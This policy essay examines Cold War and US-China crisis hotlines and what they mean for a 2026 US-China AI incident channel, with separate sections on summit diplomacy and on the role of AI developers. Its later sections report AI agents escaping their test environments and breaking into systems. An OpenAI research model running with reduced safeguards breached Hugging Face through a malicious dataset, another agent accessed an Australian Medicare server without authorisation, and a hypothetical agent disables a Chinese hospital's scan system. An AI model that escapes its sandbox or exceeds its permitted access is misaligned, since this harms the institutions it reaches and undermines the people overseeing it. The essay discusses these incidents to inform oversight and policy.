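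In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow the following spring. These permanent offices exchange notices required by other agreements, first of all on missile launches. Since 1988 each side has had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead will land. The centers left crisis negotiations to leaders and diplomats. Even when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices.

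### The American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China have had military channels for almost thirty years, but these have often failed when one side most wanted to talk. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement they signed in January 1998 set up regular talks about safety at sea and in the air, but it set no rules for ships or pilots and did not require either side to report accidents.

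On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from China's Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials had trouble reaching senior Chinese officials in the first hours, and Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later complained that the Chinese sometimes did not answer the phone when difficult issues arose. The governments resolved the crisis through the American embassy, with a letter that expressed regret but did not accept blame.

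In 2008 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to open a telephone line. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used such hotlines, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

China has also stopped talks to show displeasure. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled calls between senior commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. Diplomats were still in contact, but the refusal left out the officials responsible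 for the aircraft and ships.

This was part of a longer pattern. The Pentagon said Beijing had "denied, cancelled or ignored" requests to talk, the NZ Herald reported in November 2023. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that month to restore several channels, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. Washington has used the same tactic. It suspended military contacts in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown and renewed them only in 1993 (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*).

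### Do safety rules encourage unwelcome behaviour?

China has a serious argument for its reluctance. It objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where it claims a right to restrict foreign military activity. The United States holds that every country's forces may operate there. If China agreed to rules for encounters between the two militaries, it would in effect be helping to make the surveillance flights safe and routine. People sometimes compare such an agreement to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. An American crew that fears a collision may keep further away, so some risk works in China's favour.

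The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* reports that China has resisted agreements on matters from arms control to rules of engagement because they might limit its military options or endanger its strategic position. A weaker military may gain from keeping a stronger one unsure of what it will do.

American officials reply that the flights are lawful and will continue with or without an agreement, so refusing one mainly endangers pilots on both sides. They can also point to the Incidents at Sea agreement. The Soviet Union did not approve of American surveillance by signing it, and the rules protected Soviet ships too.

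The aftermath of the 2001 collision supports the American side on one important point. The United States had nearly lost a crew, but it resumed surveillance flights off China within about five weeks. The danger may have affected how close later flights came, but it did not end them. The American argument is weaker on whether an agreement would reduce incidents. China accepted non-binding rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade.

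The Soviet agreement probably worked better partly because both navies sailed all over the world and followed each other, so captains on both sides needed protection. Off the Chinese coast, American forces do most of the watching, while Chinese forces do most of the intercepting. AI incidents could be more like the Soviet case, because the United States and China both have developers whose AI agents might do damage abroad, as well as hospitals and power grids that a foreign agent could damage.

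### What makes a channel work

The channels that worked had several of these practical features, but none had all of them. The last column shows what each feature might mean for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in 2026.

| Working part | Precedent | For an AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Notification threshold | The 1971 list of events that require a warning | Named events, such as an agent entering a foreign government network |
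| Permanent staff | Hotline translators on duty day and night | Translators, plus engineers who can read an agent's logs |
| Agreed formats | Launch notices with a date, a launch area and an impact area | Fixed fields for the model, the developer, the systems affected and whether the agent is still running |
| Drills | Hourly test messages | Exercises that include the developer, which has the logs |
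| Insulation from political quarrels | Launch notices that continued after 2023 | A promise to keep the channel open when other talks stop |
| Authority to answer | Prompt delivery to the head of government | An official who may reply before the leadership has a full position |

A reporting threshold is probably the hardest of these to agree on. If it is too low, the staff will receive reports of every minor fault and may miss a serious one. A threshold that is too high lets a government keep quiet until the damage is obvious. The two sides could begin with a low threshold for routine technical notices and a much higher one for alerting a leader. The risk reduction centers and the hotline divide their work in roughly this way.

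A warning must also reach the people who will react to the event. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket off Norway's coast. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach Russia's warning-radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had a threshold for giving notice and a format for it, and both governments had staff to handle it. A drill that tracked a test notice all the way to the radar crews might have exposed the gap.

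Channels between the United States and China have most often lacked insulation from politics and officers with the authority to answer. An officer who needs political approval to pick up the phone cannot keep the conversation separate from politics. Chinese officers probably have little freedom to speak for their government before the Communist Party's leaders have decided on a position. Adding more hotlines will not change this, but junior staff could at least have standing permission to confirm that a message has arrived and to state a few facts, such as whether an AI agent is still active.

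How well a channel is insulated from political disputes also depends on what each side would lose by stopping it. China lost little in the short term by cancelling the maritime talks, and doing so sent a signal about Taiwan. If Washington or Moscow stopped sending launch notices, the other would be more likely to mistake a missile test for an attack. An AI channel will be easier to protect if both governments come to depend on it for routine warnings.

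### What a channel cannot do

Even a channel with all these parts cannot settle which side is right. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships Yorktown and Caron, which were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied. The two navies had an agreement and met every year, but the agreement covered the high seas, and the dispute was about whose law applied near the coast. Separate negotiations and a joint statement on the law ended the dispute in 1989.

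A message sent over an official line can still be false. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Johnson denied Arab charges that American aircraft had joined the fighting, and reminded Kosygin that he knew where the American carriers were. The Soviets checked with their own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed his denial. The charges then disappeared from the Soviet press, although Kosygin never told Johnson about the check. Soviet leaders could believe the denial because they had independent evidence.

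With AI, the evidence is usually on a developer's servers in the other country. The United States and Russia faced some of this difficulty after they agreed in 2013 to add a link for cyber incidents, as the Associated Press reported at the time. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the new arrangements to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia gave a noncommittal reply and has always denied interfering.

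Finally, neither side can force the other to answer a hotline. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Pentagon opened a line to Russian commanders to avoid accidental clashes. The Russians "did pick up" when the Americans tested it, a spokesman said, according to The Independent's *Hello?*. But in November 2022, after a missile killed two people in Poland, the top American general, Mark Milley, tried to call his Russian counterpart and could not get through. Western governments had radar tracks and wreckage to examine, and within a day they worked out without Russian help that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's own air defences. A government hit by an AI agent may have much less evidence, and it could easily take an unanswered call as an admission that the attack was deliberate.

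## Talks between the United States, China and Russia on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, with a gap of about eighteen months. They agreed in September 2026 to open an incident channel, but they have not said publicly how it will work. Russia joined them for a summit in Shenzhen that November, where the three leaders left AI out of their joint declaration.

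### Woodside and Geneva, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 for the two countries' first high-level talks on AI risks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The presidents agreed to start a regular government dialogue, which an account from Fudan University in Shanghai treats as the beginning of official contact on AI.

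The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

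The two governments had also sent different kinds of people, with technical experts from the United States and political and foreign policy officials from China, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that this was because Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks, while Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier treated talks on climate. China's technology ministries had only a supporting role, so its delegation probably included few people who could explain how Chinese laboratories test their models.

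In November 2024 Biden and Xi still agreed in Lima not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem particularly interested, and the talks lapsed.

### The revival in 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had held back from general release. The model's skill at breaking into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

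Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that week that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Many of them saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. But Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. The presidents had moved faster than their officials, so the new policy depended heavily on the two of them.

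American specialists also disagreed about whether China took the risks seriously. Sullivan thought Chinese leaders cared more about using AI throughout their economy than about building a system that could match people at any intellectual task, so the risk of losing control of one seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted this. He believed China was behind because it lacked computing power, and that its technologists understood the risks well. If Remler is right, Beijing might present its weakness as restraint and ask for concessions in return.

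The disagreement began to matter less over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and loss of control was no longer theoretical. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the break-in made regular communication more important. It also criticises the Chinese government for never publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

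Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the United States and China to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the coming round would be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

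Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes consultations on economic and trade issues and mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. The American side said more about AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel for dialogue, and Stan reports that the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

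Bessent and He are the two governments' main trade negotiators. They are in some ways well placed to lead AI talks because they meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But their staffs know more about tariffs than about computer intrusions, and either government could hold up AI talks to win concessions on soybeans or rare earths. Asia Society warns that leaders will get "a channel rather than a process" if they endorse the idea without agencies able to test models and set thresholds.

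### The agreement of 25 September

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The White House published the results late on 25 September and the Chinese government followed the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
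| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The texts are so similar that the two governments had clearly agreed on most of the wording. The difference in names is harmless as long as the American government uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. If a later administration took the words literally, American officials might argue that the channel did not cover old or small models, which can still do a lot of damage and which the Chinese text would still cover.

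Neither text defines an incident, and both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views, which commits neither side to anything. The American side seems to have intended this. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Xi said the two sides could work together to guard against misuse of AI.

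### What the channel could carry

Analysts have suggested some of the details the governments left out, but they disagree about when a government should send a warning. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that injure people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

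These thresholds would give different results for the Australian breach of June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got into closed parts of a government website. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's individual health records. Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's would not, because nobody was hurt and little was lost. The American proposal for alerts about national security threats could be read either way, since a government may consider any foreign intrusion into its computers a security matter.

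The lower threshold is probably better for a first warning, because in the early hours a developer can often tell that its agent has entered someone else's network but not how much harm it has done. However, a government might fear that each report would embarrass its companies.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it. It could still help after an attack by criminals. If criminals in a third country used an American model to damage a Chinese port, for example, Washington could deny involvement and share what it knew about them. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders.

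The governments have not said who will staff the channel. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical people, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He also says each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government could promise in good faith to share warnings but not receive any from its companies.

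EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also do not cover what either side should do after a warning. The receiver might have to reply within an hour, for example, or only read the warning.

Secrecy may be the hardest of these problems. The engineers trying to stop an agent need to know how it got in. But if it used a previously unknown flaw, Chinese intelligence could learn from the warning how to enter every other system with the same flaw, including American ones. The agent's logs would also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information. Chan suggests they start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical details, such as the internet addresses an agent is using. That would help a hospital block the agent but would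 not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

Expectations are therefore low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to concede much. McGuire still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

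The channel also covers only two countries. Australia, whose government had an OpenAI model in its systems in June, is not part of it. Under a collective security system, a country in that position would at least have a promise of help, even if that promise proved hard to keep.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California is testing an AI agent over a weekend. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds a password that works on the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and disables the system that stores patients' scans. Surgeons begin to postpone operations. The times below are invented, but the rules described as missing are absent from the arrangements that the US and Chinese governments have made public.

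1. The hospital's technicians notice the failure within minutes and assume that criminals want a ransom. In California an engineer reads the agent's logs six hours later and realises what it has done. The two governments have not agreed on how closely developers must watch for damage outside their own systems, so this could have taken six days.
2. The developer stops the agent and calls its lawyers. It tells the American government at hour 12. Nothing in the September agreement requires a company to report to its government, or sets a deadline for doing so.
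3. American officials discuss whether to warn Beijing. Some want to wait until they know whether any patients were harmed. They have no agreed threshold that would end the argument.
4. At hour 18 they decide to send a warning, and someone has to find the right person in Beijing on a Sunday night. Neither government has named an office to send or receive it.
5. The officials draft the message. The developer wants to leave out the model's name, and an intelligence agency objects to describing the flaw the agent used. No agreed format tells them what they must include.
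6. A Chinese official receives the warning at hour 20. By then China's security services have traced the intrusion to American servers and have begun to prepare a response. There is no rule that the official must confirm receipt, or must tell the security services and the hospital.
7. The security services ask whether the American account is true. A spy agency caught inside a hospital network might also call it an accident. The logs are in California, and the two sides have not agreed what evidence one should show the other.
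8. Stopping the agent in California does not remove a program it has left in the hospital's network. The developer knows best how to find it, but China may not want American engineers in the network of a public hospital. No procedure exists for helping at a distance.
9. Beijing has to decide what to say in reply and whether to hold back its own response while it waits for more information. It has made no promise to do either.

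The United States could close the gaps in the second and third steps on its own. It could require developers to report within a few hours and decide in advance that any entry into a foreign hospital justifies a warning. American developers might object, though, if their Chinese rivals had no similar duty to report.

The seventh step is much harder because it depends on trust. Shortly before the Shenzhen meetings, Christopher LaRoche welcomed the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* but wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An early warning would help somewhat, because an attacker who wanted the damage to continue would have little reason to tell the victim how to stop it. If the American message reached Beijing before Chinese investigators had traced the agent, and its advice worked, Beijing would have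 some reason to believe the rest of the message.

Chinese investigators could also find the agent first and ask Washington about it before the developer has told anyone. The honest American answer would be that the government did not know, which suspicious Chinese officials could easily take for evasion. The two governments could agree now on a standard first reply that confirms receipt of the question, names the companies being asked and gives a time for the next message. This reply would reveal no secrets, and it would give officials on each side something to show colleagues who wanted to retaliate at once.

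### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the two countries were still establishing the channel, so it was apparently not yet in use.

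Testing would be a sensible first subject for talks, because each side could describe how it checks whether a model can help someone build a weapon without handing over the model or the results. But testing was something the United States wanted, and China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor human control, according to EconoTimes.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), the Americans said afterwards that China had not fully kept its promises on farm purchases and rare earths.

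Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that as the exchange. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Trump announced that they had also agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He told Fox News that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The White House did not answer a request for details about the agreement.

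The November meetings produced a warmer tone and some spoken assurances, but no public statement from that week specified a threshold, an office or a deadline for replies. The governments may have settled some of these details in private, as they would probably prefer to do with security matters, but companies and hospitals cannot follow rules they have not seen.

The US and Chinese militaries had a more productive month. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China broke off these maritime talks in 2022, so politics can disrupt them. But they have named participants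 and written rules to review, which the AI dialogue does not yet have in public.

### The Shenzhen summit of three

On the afternoon of 19 November, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin at a lakeside villa in Shenzhen. The leaders of the three countries had never met together in person before. Their joint declaration had four points, which Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) sets out in Romanian:

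- They would support reform of the United Nations so that it could respond better to global challenges.
- They would increase the production and supply of refined oil products for the benefit of all countries.
- The International Criminal Court and similar bodies should not abuse their powers, and should respect the consent of states and the immunity of state officials.
- A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

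None of these points mentions AI, and the declaration gave no timetable for carrying them out. It mentioned neither Russia's war in Ukraine nor the American conflict with Iran. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

The meeting looked like the beginning of a directorate in several ways. The members had chosen themselves, and all three leaders spoke of a special or joint responsibility for peace. According to the official Chinese account in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for regular high-level exchanges and for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" to reduce misjudgments between the powers. He also wanted them to consult in advance on major sensitive issues and respect one another's red lines. Most of this resembled the great-power diplomacy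 of 1815. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that officials of the three countries would keep coordinating after the summit.

The point about the International Criminal Court comes closest to what a directorate does, because three countries that do not belong to the court were telling its members how it should behave. The court has more than a hundred members and has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023. The three powers have less freedom to change the United Nations, because two-thirds of all members, including Britain and France, must ratify any amendment to its Charter.

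In other respects the group is far from a concert of powers. It has no fixed meetings, whereas the four powers promised each other in 1815 to hold them, and it has not yet handled a crisis. The Concert of Europe earned its reputation by dealing with disputes such as the one over Belgium. The obvious disputes in 2026 were the wars in Ukraine and Iran. One of the three countries was fighting in each, and they left both wars out of their talks.

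Putin said Russia was ready to work with China and the United States to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI. The other two had little reason to accept. Russia builds few advanced models, and Trump suggested the next day that no country came close to the United States and China. Washington had also spent the autumn arguing against international governance of AI. Russia has a much stronger claim to join talks on AI and nuclear weapons. The promised nuclear dialogue could cover that subject, although the declaration does not mention it.

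The hosts presented the summit as good for other countries too. Xi said that the world is at peace when major powers live in harmony and falls into turmoil when they clash. Wang called the meeting a "new paradigm" for how the powers deal with each other. European leaders compared it to the 1945 Yalta conference, where American, Soviet and British leaders shaped post-war Europe. Putin answered that Yalta had not divided the world but had "codified the existing reality".

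Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London thought the attack on international courts was the most interesting part. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he told Reuters in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said a "Yalta format" would not bring peace without the Europeans. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the words on nuclear war but wanted action on disarmament.

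Some of this criticism overstates the summit's power, since a non-binding declaration can hardly dictate anything. Eyal's worry is more persuasive as a forecast. The three powers agreed most easily about a court that none of them has joined and that inconveniences one of them. They avoided subjects on which one of them would have had to make a concession. If they ever took up AI together, they might well begin with limits on other countries' models.

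### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department published rules that limit who may use some advanced chips and servers remotely. Export controls have mostly tried to keep the chips themselves out of China, but a Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. The new rules target this kind of use. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times.

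The Associated Press, however, reported in an article carried by The Straits Times that Trump had held off on tougher limits on China's access to chips, apparently to avoid insulting Beijing. The two accounts may concern different measures, since he could have allowed the rules on remote use while refusing tougher limits.

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The talks produced no joint statement. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either the Geneva talks or the Lima statement.

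Bessent told CNBC that competition with China had nothing to do with a shared rule that a human must be involved before any major military operation. That is reasonable for a rule that would not set either side back in that competition. But in the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said that any AI-based attack comes from them, even though agents from an American company had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government service only months before. An official who believed his claim would be slow to look for an American AI agent in a Chinese hospital's systems.

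Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". That remark and new limits on the chips China can rent give Chinese officials some grounds for thinking that American safety proposals are also meant to keep China behind. They raised export controls in Geneva when the Americans wanted to discuss safety, and the new limits give them more to complain about. The United States could answer that it kept a hotline with the Soviet Union while facing Soviet missiles, and that rivals need a warning line more than friends do. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, less than a month before the trade truce was due to expire.

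## AI developers as participants

Governments can promise to warn each other about AI incidents, but a company will usually have the information they need to do so. Developers run the agents, keep the logs and can stop a training run. A directorate made up only of states would therefore depend on companies that had made no commitments to it. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 illustrate this dependence and show that a developer can have the evidence for weeks without noticing it.

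### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software. The intruder then gained wider access and moved through the company's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still needed OpenAI to identify the source of the attack. OpenAI traced it mainly to an unreleased research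 model it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several early signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period probably left out most of the early warning signs.

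Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but the director of a Chinese hospital would be harder to convince of that.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

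Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Dates and times are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
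| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the country's signals intelligence agency and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach | 92 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, and counting from that date gives the usual figure of 84 days between the breach and OpenAI telling the government.

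OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that it is better to give notice "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

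No government could easily have found these incidents on its own. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By comparison, Britain's £100 million for its AI Safety Institute comes to about £137,000 a day over two years.

### What the delay would do to a warning between governments

An incident channel could not have shortened the first 54 days after the break-in, because apparently nobody knew about it. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before the Australian government did. The 72-hour reporting limit that GCSP suggests would have shortened this second delay. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, the warning would have gone out by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the break-in.

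Suppose the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, whose investigators had found the test file in July and traced it to the United States. Because an intruder who writes a file to a server and reads it back may be preparing something worse, Beijing would have asked Washington for an explanation. American officials could truthfully have said that they knew of no such operation. A message in September attributing the file to a research agent would have looked like a cover story, and China might have retaliated by then.

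A hospital that loses its computers would notice within minutes, so its case would be closer to Hugging Face's. Its government would know about the damage at once, but might wait five days or more to learn who was responsible. Most of that wait would depend on how quickly a developer recognised its own agent.

The Australian government also lost time. Services Australia took a day and a half to find OpenAI's email and rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after OpenAI reported it. A channel with permanent staff should prevent most of this, provided developers know about it and someone there can judge how serious a report is.

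### Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the developer Inflection AI, made the best-known case for giving companies a formal place beside states. They argued that outside China a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, and that governments neither understand nor control the technology. They therefore proposed that companies attend international summits on AI and sign any agreements that result. States would keep a final veto over policy, and some questions would be for governments alone.

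They proposed three bodies:

- A scientific panel would advise governments on AI's risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on climate. The UN panel created in 2025 now does something similar.
- Another arrangement would manage the rivalry between the United States and China and slow the spread of dangerous systems. A third party would propose and police the limits, partly by monitoring chips and data centres.
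- A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to crises. National regulators would support it with their expertise, and it would deal directly with the largest AI companies.

Bremmer and Suleyman based their proposed board on the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for dangers to the world's financial system. They compared the leading AI developers to banks whose collapse would endanger everyone else. They also wanted the board to be able to take down an extremely dangerous published model, or to direct national authorities to do so. That power would be useful only in the first hours after publication, before others had copied the model.

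Proponents' strongest argument for giving AI developers a formal role is that companies have to be bound by rules as well as consulted about them. Proponents also expected developers who had helped write the rules to need less costly regulation later. Governments already listen to these companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. A formal role would at least make clear what obligations the companies have in return.

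### The case against seating companies

A developer has a private interest in almost everything a directorate would discuss. If its AI agent damages a foreign hospital, the developer has the best evidence of whether this was an accident and the most to gain from calling it one. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord described below, sells the chips that a directorate might want to count or restrict. Established companies may also favour rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Suleyman was running one of the companies that would have gained a seat when he and Bremmer warned governments to guard against this kind of influence. They did not explain how governments could do so while the companies were helping to write the rules.

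The companies are also unelected, and Bremmer and Suleyman conceded that their legitimacy may not come from democracy or a social contract. They still thought effective governance was impossible without the companies. They may be right, but including companies adds to the existing complaint that directorates exclude most countries. Kenya would have no seat in a group of great powers, while a Californian company would. The proposal partly answers this by also inviting scientists, trade unions and civil society groups, but a body that large would lose much of the speed that makes a directorate attractive.

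Competition law is a more practical obstacle. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement among developers to delay their next models could look like a cartel. Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would endanger the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that even sharing safety research carries some risk, and proposes that a government or an authorised private body pass the information between companies. Congress could also write an exemption, as it did temporarily in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

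Chinese developers would raise a different problem, because American officials would probably treat a Chinese company's seat as a second seat for Beijing and assume that anything the company's engineers heard would reach Chinese intelligence. Bremmer and Suleyman described China as having built its technology companies into the state, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Chinese officials might suspect American companies of the same thing, since several of those companies work for the US military. Seating companies might therefore make governments less willing to describe the flaw that an agent had used.

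These objections apply mostly to giving companies a vote. They are much weaker against requiring a developer to send engineers, hand over logs and answer questions within hours. The Financial Stability Board is a useful model because banks have no seats on it, but national regulators can demand information from them. A developer could take part in the same way, and governments would assess its evidence.

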